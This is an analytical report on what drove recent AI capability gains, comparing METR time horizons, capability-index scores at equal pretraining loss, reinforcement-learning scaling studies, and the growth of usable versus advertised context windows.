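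Horizon estimates for individual models are very imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR warns on its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this set of tasks.

The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but it would move the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would make those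 tasks look too short. This bias, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, would make the horizons of recent models too low and their progress look slower than it was.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raise a problem that affects the date of the speedup directly. METR's method assumes that a model's chance p of completing a task that takes a person time t follows

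ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where α is higher for more capable models. Each doubling of t then makes a task harder by the same amount β, whether it goes from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, which they fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range the relationship is close to METR's assumption. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

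The leading models were crossing this flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so METR's chart probably exaggerates how much they improved in that period. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was between 19 and 30 minutes, depending on the version, and o1's was about 40 minutes. The flat stretch does not explain the growth of 2025, when the longest horizon rose from o1's 40 minutes to almost five hours in under a year. Correcting for the flat stretch would put the speedup in underlying ability somewhat later than on the raw chart, and closer to the period when labs were scaling up reinforcement learning.

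### Signs of another speedup in 2026

Progress may have sped up again since late 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the capability index. That is above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 20 points above the record that Gemini 3 Pro set in November 2025. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so scores a year apart are only roughly comparable.

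Anthropic's internal data suggest a larger change. METR's assessment of the company found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the data no longer fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, with an unchanged pace otherwise. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could be read that way.

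*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises METR's view that the pace of progress may have picked up at first for a mix of reasons, but that AI systems that automate research are probably most of the reason it has stayed high. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for this view.

The joint explanation did not predict another speedup at that date. Anthropic had sold a reasoning model since February 2025, and context windows of a million tokens were already available. A defender could say that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning further, or that it was repeating OpenAI's earlier speedup, as nostalgebraist suggests. But OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall faster in early 2026, and automated research could improve both pretraining and reinforcement learning. If any speedup can be attributed to more of the same two causes, its timing no longer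 tests the explanation.

### Why steady progress can feel sudden

People who use the models every day describe sharper changes than the indices show. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) identifies the first as the improvement in coding agents in November 2025. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which would keep trying until it reached a goal if it had the necessary tools. When Willison asked it for help with a display fault in Safari, it built its own screenshot tool and logging server to find the bug.

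Willison places the third change in September and October 2026, when models became good at 3D modelling and game design. In August, Fable 5 had made a game about a raccoon heist that looked convincing but played badly. After Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, Willison told it that a strategy game was not fun enough. The model spent 12 hours playtesting new features and rebalancing the game, and the result was very entertaining. Willison has not decided whether Fable 5.2 marks a fourth change.

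These reports could be true without a sudden rise in ability. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, describes the models of November 2025 as incremental improvements that crossed an "invisible line". Epoch AI's index is consistent with that description. Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 and GPT-5.1 scored 150.3, about the same as GPT-5's 150.0 in August. The time horizon on METR's old tasks rose more, from about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September to nearly five for Opus 4.5, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Performance on long programming tasks may have improved faster than general ability that autumn, or the increase may be noise.

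A simple calculation shows how a line of this kind can arise. Suppose a programmer can do a job by hand in 60 minutes. Giving the job to an agent takes 20 minutes of instructing and checking. If the agent fails, the programmer spends another 20 minutes finding out why and then does the job by hand. With a success rate of p, the expected time in minutes is

20 + 80 × (1 − p).

At a success rate of 45% this is 64 minutes, so the agent wastes time, but at 55% it is 56 minutes, so the agent saves time. A rise of ten points, which might take a few months of ordinary progress, makes it sensible to use the agent on every such job instead of none.

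Failure does more harm in some kinds of work than in others, so each kind has its own threshold at which using a model becomes worthwhile. Even under steady progress, models would cross the thresholds for coding, open-ended debugging and game design at different times. Faster progress would bring those times closer together, but nobody has a comparable list for earlier years, so there is no normal rate to compare with three in twelve months. People may also notice a threshold some time after models cross it. Willison recalls that many programmers spent the December holidays trying the new agents and came back in January ready to use them. These programmers discovered, at about the same time, improvements that had been building up for longer.

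### From dates to causes

Release dates are most useful for ruling out causes. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out before o1-preview, so scaled reinforcement learning of the kind used in o1 did not produce their gains unless OpenAI and Google were already using it privately. That exception matters because a lab works on a method for months before it sells a model that depends on it. Outsiders know when OpenAI released o1-preview, but not when the research behind it began to affect the company's other models.

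The dates are also evidence against the idea that longer windows were enough on their own. GPT-4 Turbo had four times the window of the GPT-4 version that METR tested, but on METR's newer tasks the two models' horizons are 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. Tasks of a few minutes rarely need 128,000 tokens, so this comparison is weak evidence about long jobs. It is consistent with the idea in claim (b) that a larger window has little effect until a model is reliable enough to use it.

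Dates alone can't show which of several changes sped up progress if the changes arrived together. A better test is to compare labs that adopted reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and longer windows at different times. If each lab's progress sped up soon after it adopted them, coincidence becomes a much less likely explanation. Identifying which change mattered would still require labs to have adopted the changes separately.

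## How much reinforcement learning adds to an unchanged base model

Release dates can't separate the effects of changes that arrived together. But if two models predict text equally well after pretraining and one scores much higher once finished, the difference should come from later training or from how people run the model. The best public comparisons of this kind are in Kaplan's December 2026 article, because Anthropic scored its own models and OpenAI's on the same capability index.

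### Equal loss and unequal scores

The table lists values from Kaplan's charts, as shown in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives matching figures for the older models, with some rounding. Losses can be compared only between models from the same lab. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

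| Lab | Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

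From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5's lower loss and higher score imply that a fall of 0.002 is worth less than one point, so almost all of the 22 points came from something the loss doesn't measure. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025 with no change in loss to three decimal places, so Anthropic's base models showed no visible improvement in prediction over those eight months. The gain works out to about 16 points a year, close to the usual pace of the frontier on Epoch AI's similar scale.

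GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a model's loss gives a rough lower limit on what it will be able to do but no upper limit, because later training can add ability that the loss doesn't reflect.

GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5, which has better pretraining, scores 10 points higher, and o3, which has more later training, scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If these gains simply added up, a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's later training would score 159. A higher score would indicate that pretraining and reinforcement learning add more together than they do separately, as some forecasts for 2026 assumed. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without a reasoning version, so the comparison doesn't show how the two combine.

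The pattern continued in 2026, when Anthropic's base models were improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 11.7 points more than Fable 5.1, with a loss 0.023 lower. Even if the lower loss explained all 11.7 points, at that rate a drop of 0.002 would explain only about one of the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An unreleased model from August had nearly the same loss as Claude Fable 5.2 (0.238 against 0.237) but scored 3.6 points less. The two may share a base model that Anthropic kept training, or they may differ in other ways.

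The index has some weaknesses. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, which could favour Claude in comparisons between the labs but matters less for comparisons within a lab. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public results overlap little, so the scores aren't interchangeable with Epoch AI's. If Anthropic's own benchmarks concentrate on skills that labs train for, the index would also make the gains from later training look larger than a more varied set of tests would.

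### What else changed between the models

Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. That is probably right, but equal pretraining loss doesn't prove it, because several other things changed after pretraining.

The length of the reasoning makes the largest difference. GPT-4o answers more or less directly, while o1 and o3 first write out long reasoning, and Ord attributes most of the gain in a similar comparison to the extra length. Tools can also raise the score on benchmarks that let models run code, because a model that has learned to check its arithmetic with a short program will do better than one that works everything out in text. Labs also change the example answers they train on and their training on human preferences from one release to the next. Neither version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a reasoning model, so the 2.9-point difference between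 them, if it isn't noise, probably came from such changes.

Equal loss also does not prove that the base models were the same. Better pretraining data can improve a model without lowering its loss on code, so some of the gain at equal loss could come from pretraining.

Pairs of models that both reason at length are better evidence of what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and the score rose by 6.5 points. The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, but that step introduced the new reinforcement learning and long reasoning together. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are another such pair, since both came after the switch to long reasoning. These pairs still don't hold everything else fixed, because the newer model may write more, use tools better or have been trained on better example answers.

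The switch to long reasoning may also explain why Ivanov found slower progress at equal loss. Ivanov estimated that open models gained 6.9 points a year, less than half the pace of the Sonnet models. All 19 models in that sample were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the one-time gain from introducing long reasoning. If that explains the slower pace, labs' later gains at equal loss should resemble Ivanov's figure more than the jump from GPT-4o to o1. Differences between open and closed labs could also account for the gap.

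### How the gains run out on a fixed set of tasks

Finished models show how much later training has added but not how much more it could add. For that, researchers need to watch a single model as its reinforcement learning continues. Khatri and colleagues did so on mathematics problems and summarised each run with the curve introduced earlier in connection with response length:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

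The pass rate R starts at R₀ and approaches the ceiling A as the computation C grows. C_mid is the amount of computation at which R reaches half of its possible gain, A − R₀, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The table shows the fraction of that gain a model has made at three levels of computation.

| Computation spent | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of C_mid | 9% | 1% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
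| Ten times C_mid | 91% | 99% |

Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 20% and has a ceiling of 65%. With B = 1, it reaches 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 42.5% at C_mid and 61% at ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase in computation would add less than four percentage points.

Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81 times the computation when B is 1, but only nine times when B is 2. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues estimated B at 2.01 for their preferred recipe, ScaleRL, and at 1.77 for a version with a different training objective, so most of the improvement came within roughly a tenfold range of computation. In the middle of that range, the curve is close to a straight line against the logarithm of computation. A lab with data only from the middle would see each doubling of computation add about the same amount, as Amodei described, and would have little warning of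 the ceiling.

The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A typical run used 80 chips, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the weights. The longest run trained the 8-billion-weight model for 7,400 steps and took 100,000 GPU-hours, as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips. The team also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion weights for each token, for about 50,000 GPU-hours. Both models are small compared with frontier models.

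Early results predicted later ones well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, leaving out roughly the first 1,500, when the pass rate rises quickly in a different pattern. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the team left out more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 0.645. Three repetitions of a smaller run produced ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so the team treats differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

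This predictability held only for stable training recipes. The team's starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the attempts exceeded their length limit. A lab with an unstable recipe could mistake that breakdown for the limit of what reinforcement learning can do.

The ceiling is specific to one model, one recipe and one set of problems. In these experiments, more computation meant repeating the same 52,000 or so problems. A lab that builds new tasks or starts from a better base model gets a new curve with a different ceiling. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises and receives rewards. A lab's total gains can therefore keep growing after individual task sets stop producing gains, though the lab has to build more tasks.

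The curve also tracks an average, which can rise for two different reasons. If the pass rate on 100 problems goes from 20% to 60%, the model may have gone from solving 60 of them in one attempt out of three to solving those 60 every time. Or it may have gone from always solving 20 problems and never the rest to always solving 60. The curve looks the same in both cases, but the model has learned to solve 40 new problems in the second and none in the first.

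### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve or enables it to solve new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. It shows how reliable a model is when k = 1, and which problems the model can solve at all, however rarely, when k is in the hundreds.

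One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens and hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On harder contest problems, two other trained models started nearly 30% ahead but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

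An invented example with two problems shows how the base model can overtake the trained model when both get more attempts. The base model solves the first problem in 5% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 3.5% to 40%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is 96%. The trained model's is 50%, because it is almost certain to solve the first problem and never solves the second.

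Reinforcement learning can make some problems harder for a model to solve because the model uses the same weights for every problem. When training makes a successful approach more likely, other approaches become less likely, including some needed for only a few problems. Yue and colleagues found that as training went on, single-attempt scores kept rising while the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

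Luck doesn't seem to account for the main finding, though a model with hundreds of attempts can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME contest, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, leaving aside an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six, though these samples are tiny. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

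They also found that the base models already assigned fairly high probability to the kind of reasoning that the trained models wrote. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find good solutions more efficiently but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve beyond the base model's. Raschka and Pachocki take a similar view of what later training does. In these tests, a model trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model, did learn to solve problems outside its original range.

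Even if this conclusion is right, reinforcement learning can still produce large gains. Someone with a question usually wants one good answer, and a right answer among 127 wrong ones is little use to a person who can't tell which it is. Yue and colleagues also found that after training with any of six common algorithms, a model's single-attempt score was still far below what the base model achieved in 256 attempts, so there was a lot left to gain from reliability alone. But the base model's abilities would limit those gains, and further progress would eventually need better pretraining or another source of new abilities.

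### Longer training and harder problems

The main objection is that the models in Yue and colleagues' tests had too little reinforcement learning. One of the programming models was trained for 832 steps. A 2025 project called ProRL used 16,000 GPU-hours to train a model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found solution strategies that the base model lacked and rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

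Besides training for longer, ProRL added a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, periodic resets, and controls that kept the attempts varied. These measures address the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed, which longer training without them would presumably have made worse. But the ProRL model had only 1.5 billion weights. A base model that small has a lot left to learn, so training may extend its range more easily than a frontier model's. Khatri and colleagues trained for over three times as many steps, but their curves show average pass rates, which can't confirm that the range grew.

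The effect may also depend on how hard the problems are. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. They sorted mathematics problems by how often one of the models solved them before training. It solved the easy problems in 30% to 60% of attempts and the hard ones at most once in 16 attempts. They then varied how many attempts the models made at each problem before each weight update.

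Making more attempts helped on both the easy and the hard problems. On the easy ones, it mostly improved the worst of several answers, which made the model more consistent. On the hard ones, it improved the best of several answers, and the model solved a larger share of the problems at least occasionally.

Simple arithmetic explains the second effect. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has an 8% chance of containing a success. The other 92% of the time, all eight fail and the model learns nothing from the problem. A group of 512 attempts has a 99% chance of containing at least one success. A lab that has enough compute for large groups can therefore train on problems from which a lab with small groups would learn almost nothing. The benefit levelled off in the experiments, and on the easy set groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512.

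These results weaken the conclusion that training narrows a model's range, but they don't overturn it. A trained model may solve more hard problems than its base model in a handful of attempts, while the base model might still solve just as many in a thousand. Cheng and colleagues also got their best results on hard problems without the penalties for drift and low variety that they needed on easy ones. ProRL relied on measures of this kind, so the best way to extend a model's range is also unsettled.

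### When reliability becomes a new ability

Part of this disagreement is about how many attempts a base model should get. Yue and colleagues note that with enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. Saying that a base model "can" solve a problem is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts. The paper's limits were roughly a hundred to a thousand, which a lab could afford.

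That limit changes the answer for long tasks. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 50-step task right half the time, and every step has to succeed. It would finish about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it would finish 61% of the time. The trained model does nothing at any single step that it couldn't do before, but it can now complete a task that the base model wouldn't have completed in any feasible number of attempts. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that a model answers in one go, and they name interaction over many turns as one way reinforcement learning might go beyond the base model.

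A model couldn't learn the 50-step task by practising it from the start, because every attempt would fail. It could start with three-step tasks, which it would finish about once in eight tries, and move to longer ones as it improved. Ordering tasks like this is called *curriculum* training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Labs that train agents on progressively longer jobs could make the same gains, as long as the attempts fit in the context window or the model can continue after compaction.

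How much credit pretraining deserves therefore depends partly on the task. If a base model already solves a mathematics problem once in a hundred attempts, it has most of what it needs, and reinforcement learning makes it solve the problem reliably. On a job with hundreds of steps, a base model may have every skill required and still be useless. To find out how much today's strongest models owe to pretraining, researchers would need to give the base and finished versions of the same large model many attempts at each task. The open models in Ivanov's sample have up to a trillion weights, and their base models are available, so outsiders could run that test on models far larger than 32 billion weights, at least with problems short enough to repeat hundreds of times.

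## Whether longer context is a cause in its own right

OpenAI's score on the capability index in Kaplan's article rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the advertised context window grew only from 128,000 tokens to 200,000. o1-preview had the same window as GPT-4 Turbo. These comparisons suggest that larger windows explain little of the improvement. Context could still have mattered if models learned to use more of the windows they already had, or if the benefit appears mainly on long agent tasks.

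### When windows grew

Early context windows were small. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018 and 8,192 for the first version of GPT-4 in 2023. Windows then grew much faster.

| Date | Model | Advertised window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million (2 million from May) |
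| September 2024 | o1-preview | 128,000 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 400,000 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million (test version) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million |

Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, with a 90% interval of 10 to 50. The trend covers models whose windows were among the ten longest at release, so part of the growth comes from other developers catching up with the longest windows. At that pace, Gemini's million-token window of February 2024 would have grown to about 10 billion tokens by late 2026. Leading models still offer about a million, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that figure for the company's flagship. Latent.Space's *Context Drought* estimates that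 windows grew just under tenfold in the two years after Gemini's release, much more slowly than cost, speed or quality improved. Advertised windows therefore grew fastest before most of the recent gains and then nearly stopped growing.

Claude Opus 4.5 is the hardest model to explain if longer context is a cause in its own right. It was central to the change in coding agents that Willison noticed in November 2025, yet Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* confirms that it has a 200,000-token window, the same size Claude 2.1 had offered almost exactly two years earlier. Anthropic has tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a million tokens of context, but METR estimated that model's time horizon at less than half that of Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 also generated fewer tokens than its predecessor, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, so it didn't need extra room for longer answers.

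Longer context may have been necessary for coding agents, which needed perhaps 100,000 tokens, more than GPT-4's original window held. But Anthropic and OpenAI both offered windows of that size by the end of 2023, so advertised window size can't explain why the agents became reliable only in late 2025.

### How much of a window a model can use

Researchers measure usable context by giving a model texts of different lengths and recording how its accuracy changes. In the simplest test, the model has to find one unrelated sentence hidden in a long text. A model can pass by matching a few words, so a high score is weak evidence that it could follow a long project.

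MRCR is a harder test in which the model reads a long conversation with several similar passages, such as eight poems on the same subject, and has to reproduce a particular one. Researchers call the passages needles, so this version has eight needles, seven of which are distractors.

Other tests require a model to combine facts. Fiction.liveBench has questions about a story. GraphWalks lists the links in a network, and the model must follow them outward from a starting point. OOLONG-PAIRS includes tasks such as listing every pair of users who both meet some condition. With 1,000 users there are 499,500 possible pairs, and no single passage contains the answer.

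Epoch AI used Fiction.liveBench and the two-needle version of MRCR to estimate the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%. It fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of length. For example, if a model scores 90% at 8,000 tokens and 70% at 128,000, the line crosses 80% at 32,000.

| Model | Release | Advertised window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (updated) | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
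| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (updated) | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

Advertised context windows are a poor guide to these lengths. Llama 4 Scout's window is 50 times as long as o3's, but its accuracy fell to 80% at less than a two-hundredth of the length at which o3's did. Only reasoning models stayed above 80% beyond 100,000 tokens.

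Three Claude models appear twice in Epoch AI's data, once with a label that seems to mark a thinking budget of 8,000 tokens. Thinking made their usable context four to five times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 2,300 tokens to 11,200, with the same weights and the same advertised window. Part of the growth in usable context therefore probably comes from reasoning training and longer thinking, and counting that part as a separate cause would count the same gains twice.

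The individual estimates are very rough. Epoch AI reports that the best usable length rose more than 250-fold in nine months, but its two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ ninefold. The 877,000-token figure is partly an extrapolation, because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000. On MRCR with eight needles, the same model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) also expects length to matter more in practice than in its tests, because real applications are usually much more complex.

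By 2026, models scored much higher on the harder tests. The GraphWalks scores below are from Anthropic's system card, as Agentpedia reports them. Each score combines the share of the correct network points that a model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

| Test | Model | Shorter input | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% (1 million) |
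| MRCR, eight needles | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% (1 million) |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GraphWalks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes the jump from 18.5% to 76% as a qualitative shift in how much context a model can use. OpenAI's models improved at about the same time. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Delivers 256K Token Accuracy in Long-Context Tests*, a secondary report on benchmark charts, says that GPT-5.1 lost accuracy beyond 64,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2 stayed accurate up to 256,000.

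This timing fits the claim better if "longer context" means the context models can use well, rather than the advertised window. Progress may have sped up again around the start of 2026, when both labs' models became better at using long inputs. But coding agents changed slightly earlier. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.6 finds buried details that Opus 4.5 would miss, so the largest reported improvement in Claude's long-context retrieval came after the November release. Each new model also differed from the last in many other ways, and its long-context score may have risen because the whole model improved.

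### The same model with different windows

Changing the window while keeping the model fixed avoids this problem. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on repairing software and completing command-line tasks, with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. At each size, it compared five ways of handling a full window. One ended the attempt with an error, while the others replaced old tool outputs with short markers, summarised the history, or combined such methods.

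Managing the context improved accuracy less as the window grew. Most of the benefit came from preventing attempts from ending early. Agents worked for longer but otherwise behaved much as before. The shrinking effect suggests that overflow had become much less of a problem by 128,000 tokens on these tasks, so a million-token window would probably add little. Tasks that take a person several days could be different.

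The AI Security Institute compared three generations of Claude and GPT models and started compaction at 130,000 tokens for all of them, so larger windows can't have produced the newer models' better results. The newer models may have used those tokens better or written better summaries during compaction, which would be gains in skill at a fixed context length.

### Reinforcement learning at different lengths

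Testing the joint effect in claim (b) requires experiments that vary both training and length. Khatri and colleagues' mathematics runs did this with allowances of 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. For agents, the closest test is *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter model to search the web. The search engine was sensitive to wording, so the agent often had to try several names or phrases before it found the right page, and the results of failed searches filled its context.

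With a budget of 64,000 tokens, 67.0% of attempts ended in a valid answer. With 128,000 tokens, 99.9% did, and training was more stable. A valid answer is not necessarily correct, but the larger budget let the model learn from searches that the smaller one would have cut off.

With a 128,000-token context, the average reward during reinforcement learning stayed flat until Nong and colleagues kept only the five most recent tool outputs in full, along with all of the model's reasoning and actions. The reward then rose steadily, and the trained model beat the starting model by 8.7, 3.9 and 2.1 percentage points on three search benchmarks. To measure the joint effect of training and context length, they would also have needed the starting model's scores at both lengths. Their result shows that a short context can hold back reinforcement learning, and that a longer one can fail to help if it fills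 with old search results.

Other experiments give mixed results:

- *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) raised a model's window from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in both training and use. Accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose from 27.3% to 39.0%, with little change on other tests. Because the model could also think for longer during the test, Ord's explanation fits this result too.
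- *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found that coding models trained with longer output limits became more accurate. Models that started with a short limit wrote shorter and less varied answers, and after enough training they barely recovered when the limit was raised. In this case, length during training affected what the models learned.
- *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) found no steady benefit in coding. A 16,000-token limit gave the best single-attempt pass rate, 33.6%, but limits of 1,000, 4,000 and 30,000 all gave between about 31% and 32%. With five attempts per problem, the 2,000-token limit did best. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them.

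Developers also compromise on training length, which shows they don't regard full-length training as essential. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained its agents with 64,000 tokens and 60 turns but ran their final test with 128,000 tokens and 150 turns. The shorter attempts saved computation, and shorter interactions can make training more stable. Amodei blamed this kind of mismatch between training and test lengths for models' poor results at long lengths.

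Another approach is to lengthen the attempts in stages. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) increased the length from 65,000 to 131,000 tokens, and *QwenLong-L1* (2025) increased the input length from 20,000 to 60,000 tokens. Both also made the practice problems harder between stages, so comparing the stages can't isolate the effect of length.

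None of these experiments includes all four versions of a model needed for a clean test of claim (b), and the longest context among them is about the size of GPT-4 Turbo's. They support a joint effect at lengths where attempts were reaching the limit. Public research hasn't settled whether reinforcement learning at a million tokens produces a joint effect.

### Working without a longer window

An agent can also avoid needing a large window. The most common method is compaction, which summarizes earlier context but loses information. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, explains that each summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An agent that forgets why a fix failed may try it again.

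Poor compaction can also damage training. *T1* (2026) describes a run in which a mismatch between the context budget and the requested summary length made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history and repeated work they had finished, and the average attempt at a task grew from 22 turns to 30. The run still produced rewards, so someone watching only the number of turns could have mistaken the repetition for more thorough work.

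Notes in files preserve more. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search its earlier windows for details the notes omit. But a model may not use such records even when it has access to them. Fan and colleagues gave their agents a tool for recovering deleted outputs, but the agents rarely used it and it didn't improve accuracy.

Better models seem to get more from notes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that file-based memory improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Both models had the same kind of memory, so the difference came from how they used it. One company's result on one game is limited evidence, but it suggests that using memory outside the context window well depends on skills that training can improve.

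By dividing the reading, a team of ten agents with 200,000-token windows can cover two million tokens, though the agent that leads them sees only what they report. Anthropic recommends its agent teams for reading-heavy work that splits into independent parts, such as reviewing a codebase. Teams are less suitable when a detail in one part changes the meaning of another, because different agents may read the two parts.

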